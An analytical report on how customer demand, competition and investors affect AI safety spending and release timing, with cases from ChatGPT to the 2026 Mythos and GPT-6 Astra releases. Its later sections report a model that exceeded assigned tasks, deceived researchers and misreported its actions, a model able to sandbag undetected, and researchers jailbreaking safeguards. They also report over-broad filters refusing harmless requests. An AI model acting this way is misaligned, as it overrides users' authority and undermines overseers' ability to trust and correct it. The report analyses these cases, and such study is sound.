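Who gave the warnings can't be the whole explanation, since security researchers gave them in all three cases. Governments also warned about DeepSeek and OpenClaw, often by banning them on work devices, which could reduce use without changing anyone's mind. Microsoft had complete control over Recall, which it had not yet released, whereas OpenClaw was already running on thousands of computers when the warnings came.

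These explanations overlap, and three cases are too few to separate them. A company could learn more by showing a clear warning to a random half of its new users, then comparing how many in each half kept using the product and how many limited its access. Erlei and colleagues did something similar when they showed people the accuracy of AI systems.

Such a test would mainly measure how far people protect themselves, but the risks also fall on others. In NIST's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, which would harm the recipients. Recall can also store private messages that other people sent to the computer's owner. Microsoft let the owner exclude messaging apps from the screenshots, but the senders could not make that choice.

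## Business customers, who pay when a model fails

Much of the pressure to make OpenClaw safer came from people who used it for real work. Businesses often have more to lose from a bad answer than individual users do. If a travel agency's chatbot misleads a customer about the law on cancelled bookings, the agency may lose the customer, pay a fine or face a lawsuit. The agency therefore has a reason to pay for reliability, even though the bad advice hurts the customer first.

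Businesses also buy more carefully. In *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, a synthesis of industry surveys, transaction data and company documents, Costa (2026) explains that a firm using three AI suppliers has to carry out three security reviews. It also has to negotiate three agreements on matters such as how long each supplier keeps the firm's data and whether the supplier can train on it. Some firms test models themselves, because suppliers can choose which benchmark results to publish. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing models by area of business. A bank can then see that a model does well on IT management but badly on regulation, and test that weakness before buying.

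But employees often get around these checks. Costa cites a Gartner report in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. In an IBM study, only 17% of organisations had technical controls to stop employees from uploading confidential data to such tools. An employee who uses a chatbot on a personal account chooses it much as any consumer would.

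### A model of who pays for safety

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much companies would spend on safety if they cared only about profit. One provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. The AI lowers the firms' production costs, but it also causes accidents that cost them money through fines or damaged reputations. The provider pays nothing for these accidents directly. In words, the profits are:

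Provider's profit = access fees − cost of running the AI − provider's safety spending

Firm's profit = sales − production costs − safety-related costs − access fee − firm's safety spending

The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally how much to produce.

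A firm's cost per unit sold, before the fee, is

c = a + b / N^β,

where N is the total amount of useful safety data, a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive the avoidable accidents are, and β measures how quickly extra data prevents them. The total is N = k + n^ρ, where k is the firm's own data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less relevant to a travel agency than the agency's own.

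Each firm adds data until one more example costs as much as it saves. If the provider has not already supplied more than this, the total is

N* = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the cost of an example and A is how much profit the firm loses when its cost per unit rises. Suppose β is 1, bA is $10 million and each example costs $10. The firm then wants 1,000 examples. If the provider's training is worth 400 of them, the firm adds 600. If the provider does more, the firm does less, but the total never falls.

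Competing firms spend more on safety than they would if they were maximising their joint profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The firm counts all of those sales as a gain, although the sales taken from rivals are not a gain for the industry as a whole.

Tsoy also compares the firms' choice with the level that maximises "market welfare", which is industry profit plus the benefit consumers get from the products. The table applies the formulas to five firms, with β = 1 and the provider's contribution fixed.

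| Similarity of the firms' products (0 to 1) | Firms' safety data compared with the level best for industry profit | Compared with the level best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% more | 13% less |
| 0.5 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 0.8 | 91% more | 9% more |

Firms with very similar products can spend more on safety than is best even for market welfare, while firms with distinctive products spend less.

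Adding competitors doesn't always make AI safer. With more rivals, each firm sells less, so it saves less by making each sale safer. In the middle row, going from two firms to five would reduce each firm's safety data by about 17%, again with the provider's contribution fixed. With many firms, total investment can rise again, because the provider's training benefits all of them and the provider can collect fees from each.

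The provider tends to invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. If it can capture 40% of its clients' gains, a dollar of training that saves them $2 earns the provider only 80 cents, so it won't spend the dollar. The clients would be better off paying for the training together, but each negotiates its own fee.

### Audits, fines and liability

A regulator could require a minimum level of safety in the firms' finished products. This changes nothing if firms would have exceeded the minimum anyway. A minimum above what they would have chosen makes firms invest more, and the provider invests at least as much as before. Auditors could instead check the provider's AI before firms adapt it. Firms would then do less training themselves, but total safety would not fall. A moderate requirement on the provider can raise industry profit, because it gets the provider to do training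 that the firms would together have been willing to pay for.

Fines reduce accidents by making them more expensive for firms. If β is 1 and a fine doubles the cost of avoidable accidents, firms use 41% more safety data and have about 29% fewer of those accidents. They also make less profit from AI, which Tsoy notes might slow adoption. A firm might keep using human staff instead, and very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies for safety training avoid these problems but cost public money.

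Whether the law holds the provider or the firm responsible may matter little. In an extension of the model, Tsoy moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider and lets the two sides negotiate over safety training as well as price. The provider raises its fee to cover the liability, and profits and safety stay the same. Adding new liability does increase investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes AI less profitable, which can reduce investment.

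The market-welfare measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix and finds that including it doesn't always justify more safety spending. Safer AI lowers firms' costs, so they sell more, and if many accidents are unavoidable, the extra sales cause more accidents. Harm to strangers affects the firms only if it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or lost business.

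The theory covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. It assumes that the firms are alike, that regulators enforce rules perfectly, and that AI doesn't let one firm drive its rivals out of business. It also assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful, which leaves out cases where a model refuses harmless requests.

The main model also has only one provider, so it can't show what happens when OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same clients. According to a brief appendix on several providers, fees would fall but safety investment would stay the same, as long as something makes switching difficult. None of the versions includes a release date, so a provider can spend less on safety but can't launch early to beat a rival. The results therefore bear on what firms will pay for and only indirectly on the timing claim.

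### Why firms choose and change suppliers

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on business purchasing. It covers what firms and app developers used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, and on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and a third has a position at Amazon.

Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet they processed only about a quarter of the text on OpenRouter in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks miss some differences in capability, or that buyers worry about privacy, weaker brands or poor customer support. Concerns about privacy and support would fit Tsoy's account of firms paying to avoid trouble, but the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The open-source share had reached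 45% in August, before xAI's closed coding model Grok Code Fast 1 became popular. Worries about privacy probably didn't grow enough in four months to explain the drop.

Firms also don't always buy the most capable model. In December 2025, about 90% of the text went through models scoring roughly 0.6 or lower on an intelligence index, when the best available scored above 0.7. Programmers used more capable models (0.51 on average) than people who needed translations (0.32). But the median score rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the year. In a later version of the research, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the economists say firms use lower prices to buy better AI.

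*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter, reports that customers continued to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% versus 72.9%) and cost more than twice as much per input token. Customers may have found Claude better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, or their coding tools may have worked better with it. Gemini had also only just launched, at first in a free version with usage limits.

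Surveys record customers' stated motives, but most come from companies with a stake in the answers. In 2024, the investment firm Menlo Ventures asked organisations why they had moved to a new model. According to the summary quoted by Willison (2024), 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which promotes its models as safe. The "security and safety" category also combines protection of the customer's data with the model's behaviour, and its lead of two to five points is too small to show that safety matters most.

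Firms can also test for the quality they need. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, originally used only OpenAI's models. Costa reports that it added models from Anthropic and Google in 2025, after seven models beat its original system on Harvey's own legal tests. Three of the seven came from OpenAI's rivals. Harvey, as a business customer, did choose more capable models, but it judged them on the work its clients pay for.

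Most firms seem slow to leave a supplier. In a 2025 Menlo survey that Costa cites, only 11% of teams had changed providers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. Demirer and colleagues' usage data show a similar pattern for Anthropic, whose new Sonnet models mostly replaced older Sonnet models. As with consumers, a supplier that launches after its rival may therefore mainly risk losing new business.

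Menlo estimated that companies' spending on generative AI grew from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $37 billion in 2025. It also estimated that Anthropic's share of their spending on language models rose from 12% to 40% over the same period, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. In a market growing this fast, a company can lose a lot of market share without many customers leaving, if enough of the new spending goes to its competitors.

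Costa argues that firms increasingly buy from several suppliers at once. In a January 2026 survey of 100 executives at very large companies, run by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in OpenAI, 81% said their company was using or testing at least three families of models. But Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others put over 90% of their usage through one. Both findings may be correct, since the survey covers larger companies and counts models they are only testing. The usage data also end in mid-2025 and seem to come from Azure, so they would miss what firms buy elsewhere.

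### Letting staff use a new model

OpenAI promotes safety when it sells to businesses. In a test of tasks where a mistake could expose confidential information or delete data, GPT-6 Astra produced 89% fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. OpenAI designed and ran this test, so the figures are better evidence of what it thinks businesses want than of how the products compare. Business customers can also restrict which websites and applications Astra uses, and some API customers can arrange for OpenAI not to retain their data.

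When Astra launched, OpenAI left it off by default for large organisations. Administrators had to turn it on for everyone or for particular roles, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. Even organisations that had signed up for early access to new models had to turn it on separately, and it would not switch on automatically after two weeks.

This arrangement lets a cautious bank wait while a software start-up uses the model immediately. It also gives the bank less influence over the release date, since OpenAI can launch for eager customers without forcing the model on anyone else. Caution among businesses then delays the use of a model more than its release.

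The default may reflect cost as well as safety. An administrator might keep Astra off just to control spending. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Costa reports that 79% of enterprises overspent their AI budgets in the past year.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has urged firms not to rely on their suppliers' promises. Nadella's *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) compares AI models to employees with access to important systems, who can make mistakes or be compromised even if they mean no harm. He wants firms to limit what a model can reach, keep records it can't alter, and make sure an authorised person can stop it mid-task. These controls should sit outside the model so it can't bypass them. Microsoft sells cloud and security services to businesses, so this advice also suits its commercial interests.

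Nadella repeated the advice at an Australian bank's event in November. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, argued that the advice was no reason to slow adoption. He wanted firms to bring in AI the way a bank hires people, by giving each agent an identity and limited authority and logging what it does.

Such controls could strengthen or weaken the demand for safer models. Good records would show a firm how often each model makes mistakes, which would help it choose a reliable one. But a bank that can stop an agent before it sends a payment may accept a less reliable model that is cheaper or more capable.

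## Claude in 2022 and GPT-5.2 in 2025: two release dates chosen with rivals in view

Customers' preferences affect a release date only if managers act on them. This is easiest to see when a company has a working model and must decide when to launch it. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but waited to release it. In December 2025, just after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI reportedly moved up the launch of GPT-5.2.

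### Anthropic holds Claude back

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company's 2022 decision delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months. He said the technology was so new that staff "weren't sure of the safety properties", and they weren't sure they wanted to start a race. Anthropic arguably gave up the chance to have ChatGPT's success, he said, and the delay had "real commercial consequences" but set the company's culture. In 2026 he called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

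Amodei has an interest in telling the story this way. At the 2025 talk, the interviewer had just asked him for examples to answer a cynic who thinks Anthropic's mission is marketing.

Anthropic's loss from launching second is also hard to estimate, since nobody knows whether a chatbot from a little-known start-up would have caught on as ChatGPT did. Anthropic was able to recover whatever it lost, though catching up with OpenAI took about three years, according to Inside Retail. By August 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to TIME figures in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026).

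### Did the delay slow anyone down?

Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, according to NDTV, so a six-month delay would have begun around September 2022. Only the first two or three months of the delay could have postponed a race, because OpenAI started one by releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic must have had other reasons for the remaining months, such as testing the model or getting the product ready.

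OpenAI released a chatbot before Anthropic did. It had planned to release GPT-4 and a few chatbots in early 2023, according to a New York Times story reprinted by Khaleej Times. Executives changed their minds, partly because some feared that rivals would upstage them with their own chatbots, and partly because an early release would bring in feedback. They had staff update an older, unreleased chatbot instead. Staff suddenly had two weeks to launch it, according to one person who spoke to reporters for a story carried by Inside Retail. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

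Some people who follow AI safety suspect that OpenAI's staff had heard about Claude. If they are right, OpenAI's fear of rivals would have been more concrete and the delay less useful. Even so, a rumour about a model probably puts less pressure on competitors than a public launch does.

Amodei has compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, according to *Prisoner’s dilemma* (2024), a blog's excerpt from a profile of Anthropic. In this problem from game theory, two players would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by betraying the other. The numbers below are invented profits for company A:

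| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 6 | 1 |
| A launches | 8 | 3 |

Launching earns company A two more than waiting, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both launch and each earns 3 instead of the 6 it would have earned if both had waited. If companies were in this position in 2022, Anthropic's restraint could not have kept any other company from launching.

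Amodei's worry about starting a race makes more sense if companies would rather wait as long as the others do. Suppose launching first earns A only 5, because a hurried chatbot would damage its reputation. A would then wait if it were sure its rival would too. If A thinks the rival will launch with probability q, waiting earns 6 − 5q on average and launching earns 5 − 2q, so A launches if q is above one third. Restraint can then prevent a race, but only if rivals know about it and expect it to last. A company that quietly keeps a model in reserve doesn't make its rivals think it is less likely to launch, and they may think it is more likely to if they hear about the model.

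### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

Google also had an unreleased chatbot in 2022. In *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, Goldman (2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the chatbot "still had a lot of issues" and that Google would otherwise probably have launched it a few months later.

ChatGPT's popularity reportedly led Google to declare a "code red" of its own. The company gave a team 100 days to build a competitor, Quartz reported, and the manager Sissie Hsiao said it wanted "quality over speed, but fast". Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and launched it in March. Altman later said Google could have "smashed" OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023, which suggests he thought Google could have moved faster.

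Hurrying Bard's announcement was costly for Google. A demonstration included a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's shares fell 7%, losing about $100 billion in value, according to ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*.

Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023 and added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, the next month. Microsoft was already OpenAI's partner, so ChatGPT's success may have changed its plans less than it changed Google's.

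### OpenAI's "code red"

By late 2025, OpenAI was the company with an audience to defend. Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November and added it to its search engine the same day. Altman sent his "code red" memo on 1 December.

There was some evidence that ChatGPT was struggling to grow, but less that people were leaving it. It had more than 800 million weekly users, though its usage had been flat since the summer. According to an unnamed person cited in TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had alluded to slower growth on a call with investors, but it was unclear which measure she meant. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ as Rivals Surge Ahead in the AI Race* reported that people were spending more time with Gemini. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after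 ‘code red’ memo*, mentioned a decline in ChatGPT's traffic but didn't give its size.

ChatGPT also missed OpenAI's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and the company had trouble keeping subscribers, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report that Bloomberg summarised in *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). ChatGPT could have missed that target even while its audience was growing.

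Altman's memo leaked to The Information and The Wall Street Journal. According to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), he told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT for eight weeks and pause side projects such as the video generator Sora. He also postponed advertising, agents for shopping and health, and a personalised morning report called Pulse. Managers held daily calls and moved people between teams, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

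Altman's goals included fewer over-refusals and better image generation. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that he also wrote "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". He asked for "better use of user signals", which include the one-click ratings that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Schechner and colleagues reported that he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of using these signals and could now benefit from the extra engagement.

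A "code red" may sound more dramatic than it is. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told Bloomberg that the company uses them to focus on one topic (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Altman said OpenAI had declared another after DeepSeek's success early in 2025 and that he expected one or two a year (Rogelberg, *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*, 2025).

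### Did GPT-5.2 come out early?

According to TMTPost, The Verge reported on 5 December, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had moved the launch of GPT-5.2 from later that month to 9 December. OpenAI launched the model on 11 December. If the original date was in December, the launch came at most 20 days earlier than planned.

Bellan wrote that some employees reportedly asked for a later date so they could improve the model. It is unclear from this whether they wanted more safety testing, better answers or both.

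OpenAI's executives gave a different account on the record. Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, adds that business customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so a working version existed before the memo. Simo also denied that OpenAI had rushed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025).

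Much of this is compatible with the anonymous reports, because a company can work on a model for many months and still bring its launch forward by two weeks. Rogelberg reported that Simo herself said the extra resources helped speed up the launch.

Reports conflict on how finished GPT-5.2 was. TMTPost describes "Garlic" as a separate model that, in early December, still needed further training and safety evaluations. But according to Kahn, The Information later reported that Garlic was GPT-5.2's internal name. If Garlic was GPT-5.2 and still needed that work in early December, OpenAI would have had very little time for the evaluations. Alternatively, customers may have been testing an early version, or staff may have used the name for more than one model.

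A faster launch also brought users improvements sooner. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2's reasoning version made 38% fewer errors than its predecessor and that the new model responded better to people in mental distress. But competition with Google did not make OpenAI bring everything forward. On the day it launched GPT-5.2, the company postponed "adult mode", which would allow sexual content, from December to the first quarter of 2026. Axios reported that Simo said the company was still working on identifying teenagers without mistaking adults for them.

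### A warning days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people create biological weapons without the right safeguards. The model was days from release. Competitors were launching their own models, and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

Anthropic's policy was to add safeguards if a model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make such a weapon. Until those safeguards were ready, the company would have to weaken the model, block some of its answers or hold it back. Staff who test models for dangerous abilities were at a conference in Santa Cruz, so they worked from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. They offered to finish in 72 hours without sleep to keep to the schedule. Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek that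 he replied, "If you do that, you will not do a good job."

After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared. Anthropic released it slightly later than planned, and Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition.

Any harm would have fallen mostly on people who would never use Claude, and few customers would have known if Anthropic had skipped the tests. The company delayed the launch anyway. But the delay was short and the test results were reassuring, so the case doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the model had crossed the threshold and safeguards had needed months of work. Amodei also acknowledged that "You can't really fight the market head-on."

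### What moved the dates

OpenAI had no large chatbot audience to lose when it brought ChatGPT's release forward in 2022. Its executives reportedly feared that a rival would launch first. Users switching chatbots therefore can't explain the release that started the race, though the executives may have expected whoever launched first to gain a large audience.

There is stronger evidence that OpenAI feared losing users around the release of GPT-5.2 than that it actually lost them. Kantrowitz's *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* reports that, two weeks after the memo, Altman said Gemini 3 had not so far had the impact OpenAI had worried about. He defended the company's response by comparing it to responding to a pandemic, when acting early is worth more than acting later.

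When a company has so many users, even a small risk of losing some can justify a quick response before anyone has left. Suppose managers see a 10% chance that waiting would lose them 2% of their 800 million users. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.02 × 800 million = 1.6 million users. Managers who overestimate how easily people switch will hurry too much. Evidence from consumers and businesses suggests that many people add a second assistant or stay with their supplier rather than switch.

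Rivals' announcements may also matter for reasons other than user demand. A company can want first place on LMArena to impress the press, recruits or investors. A rival's launch can worry managers and give them new information. Altman said, for example, that Gemini 3 had shown weaknesses in OpenAI's products.

Investors' expectations make falling behind more damaging. Goldman reported that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion in late 2025 and had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure. In *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, Keegan summarises the Journal's reporting that Altman seemed to fear OpenAI could not pay for these commitments if ChatGPT fell out of favour.

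By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that they were under pressure to keep offering better models to justify valuations in the trillions. She cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies would spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. To profit from that investment, developers need to outpace competitors and keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which can be cheaper and which some people consider safer.

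This is good evidence of an incentive to hurry, but it doesn't connect investors to any particular release date. Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI postponed advertising during the code red, which an investor interested in quick revenue is unlikely to have wanted. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet during a funding round. The fall in Google's shares after Bard's mistake suggests that investors want successful launches as well as early ones.

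Investor pressure also partly reflects user demand, because investors value a company for the customers they expect it to have. It becomes a separate cause when a company's spending commitments make managers hurry even though customers would have waited.

Company records could help to separate these explanations:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Users leaving | Cancellations or falling use before managers changed the date, especially among people who had started using a rival |
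| Fear of users leaving | Forecasts of large losses from waiting, but few losses so far |
| A rival's announcement | A change of date within days of the announcement, before usage data came in |
| Investors' expectations | Launches timed for funding rounds or share sales, even without a rival's launch or a drop in usage |

For GPT-5.2, the most useful records would be the launch schedules from before Gemini 3's release, from just before the memo and from just after it. If the date moved in the first days after Gemini 3 came out, OpenAI was probably reacting to the announcement. If it moved only after new usage figures arrived, users probably had more to do with it. The schedule for safety tests matters too, because moving a launch up by two weeks is much less worrying if managers cut only marketing time.

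## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: releases restricted or cancelled in 2026

Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly in 2025, but in April 2026 it decided not to sell its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. That summer, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, and in September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before the planned launch. Each of the three 2026 models was, or was expected to be, better than anything its maker was selling, so users' demand for more capable models did not by itself determine when the companies released them.

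### Claude Mythos

Mythos is unusually good at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. These are flaws that a program's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Mythos could help a bank find the flaws in its own systems, or help a thief find them before the bank does.

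Most of the people at risk from Mythos's hacking skills were not Anthropic's customers. A programmer who wanted the model for building websites had little to fear from those skills and would have gained from a general release. Anthropic also said that its safety framework did not require it to hold the model back. The company therefore gave up sales largely to protect other people, although a major attack carried out with Claude would have hurt Anthropic too.

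Anthropic instead gave Mythos to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. The launch partners in its *Project Glasswing* included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free usage.

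Anthropic kept its first chatbot fairly quiet in 2022, but rivals knew about Mythos, which a data leak revealed in March 2026 and Anthropic announced in April. By June, OpenAI had a similar system that gave only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example or reached the same conclusion from its own tests.

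The public got a version of Mythos on 9 June, 63 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. That version, Claude Fable 5, is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that send most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the great majority of sessions, which never triggered the filters. Most customers therefore waited two months for nearly everything they could have wanted from Mythos. Fable 5 also cost 60% less than Mythos Preview.

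Anthropic said it made the change because its safeguards had improved. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a short test.

To launch earlier, Anthropic also accepted that its filters would block more harmless requests from users. It wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Waiting for more accurate filters would have given researchers a better product, but later. Demand for capability seems to have affected the launch date.

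Anthropic launched the model just over a week after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Nolan that the main reason for the timing was greater confidence in the safeguards. A company preparing a share sale would also want its best model on the market, so both explanations could be true.

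Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws, and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including ones from other companies, could find the same flaws.

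Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and some users complained that the model had got worse, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Neither customers nor Anthropic's own caution caused the 19-day interruption.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) later confirmed that Astra met this definition.

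OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Unlike Anthropic with Mythos, OpenAI was applying a policy it had already published, which required safeguards even for internal use of such a model.

It is hard to say how long this delayed the launch, because OpenAI had not given a release date beforehand. It released Astra 27 days after the announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) mentions rumours of a launch earlier in the summer. The delay may have been longer than 27 days if those rumours were right, or shorter if Astra needed more work anyway.

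Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before OpenAI launched Astra. The investor Gavin Baker called releasing it before Astra "quite a flex". OpenAI had said that week that Astra was coming soon. It may have launched Astra in response to Anthropic, or it may have already scheduled the launch.

Customers had good reason to want Astra. OpenAI reported that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems. The company also advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, so one of the model's selling points was closely related to the danger that had slowed its release.

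On 3 September, OpenAI gave Astra only to selected organisations, through a programme called Daybreak Access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that subscribers and developers would get it "in the coming days". The early access was meant to give businesses time to fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI kept the most powerful hacking features for a small group of trusted testers.

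Some paying users resented waiting for Astra. One wrote on Hacker News that it was "incredibly deflating to see my future as a second class citizen has already come". Another called the launch "Mythos style". The AI Downside's *‘A Very Efficient Way to Burn Your Money’* (2026) collected these comments, along with a reply from an OpenAI employee. He said that the company wanted every Plus subscriber to have Astra, not just customers on more expensive plans, and that this would take a few days while new systems scaled up.

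A few comments from one forum don't show how many customers were angry or whether any left. The wait was also much shorter than for Mythos. By 22 September, OpenAI had added two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna.

The danger of hacking slowed the launch of Astra. OpenAI still released the model, although its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, a problem the company called serious. OpenAI reported that Astra could underperform without being caught when testers told it to. The company added automatic monitoring whenever outside customers' versions of Astra used tools, at what it called a "significant compute cost".

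### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The company had planned an October launch. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But in internal tests, it went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers.

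*GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised and did not report its actions accurately.

Suppose a woman asks an agent to look for a cheaper hotel for her trip. The agent stays within scope if it compares prices and shows her the options, but exceeds it if it cancels her existing booking and pays for a new one. It reports accurately if it tells her what it did, including that one hotel's website didn't load. The report is inaccurate if the agent claims to have checked every hotel or leaves out the cancellation.

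The faults are worse together, because a false report can hide an unauthorised action. If an agent does 100 tasks a day and exceeds its authority in 1% of them, it takes one unauthorised action a day. If it also conceals a fifth of these actions, its user will miss one about every five days. She may learn that it cancelled her hotel booking, for example, only when she arrives at the hotel.

Both faults also make the model less reliable, because it doesn't do what users ask and they can't trust its account of what it did. Many customers would refuse to pay for such an agent, particularly businesses that need to know who moved money or deleted a file. OpenAI may therefore have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was a bad product. The cancellation shows that OpenAI would give up a more capable model, but it is weaker evidence than the Mythos case that a company will give up sales to protect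 outsiders.

Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, said such faults could be serious if a model had access to real people's data and accounts. He was one of several researchers who commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He welcomed the cancellation but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to pass the tests it had failed might not remove the underlying problem.

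Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, compared OpenAI to a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail, and found it "peculiar that we even debate this". He worried that groups of agents could amplify one another's failures to respect boundaries, but noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. He wanted companies to slow deployment while continuing the research. Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, called the decision a small step, said slowing development was not the point, and wanted governments to set enforceable rules.

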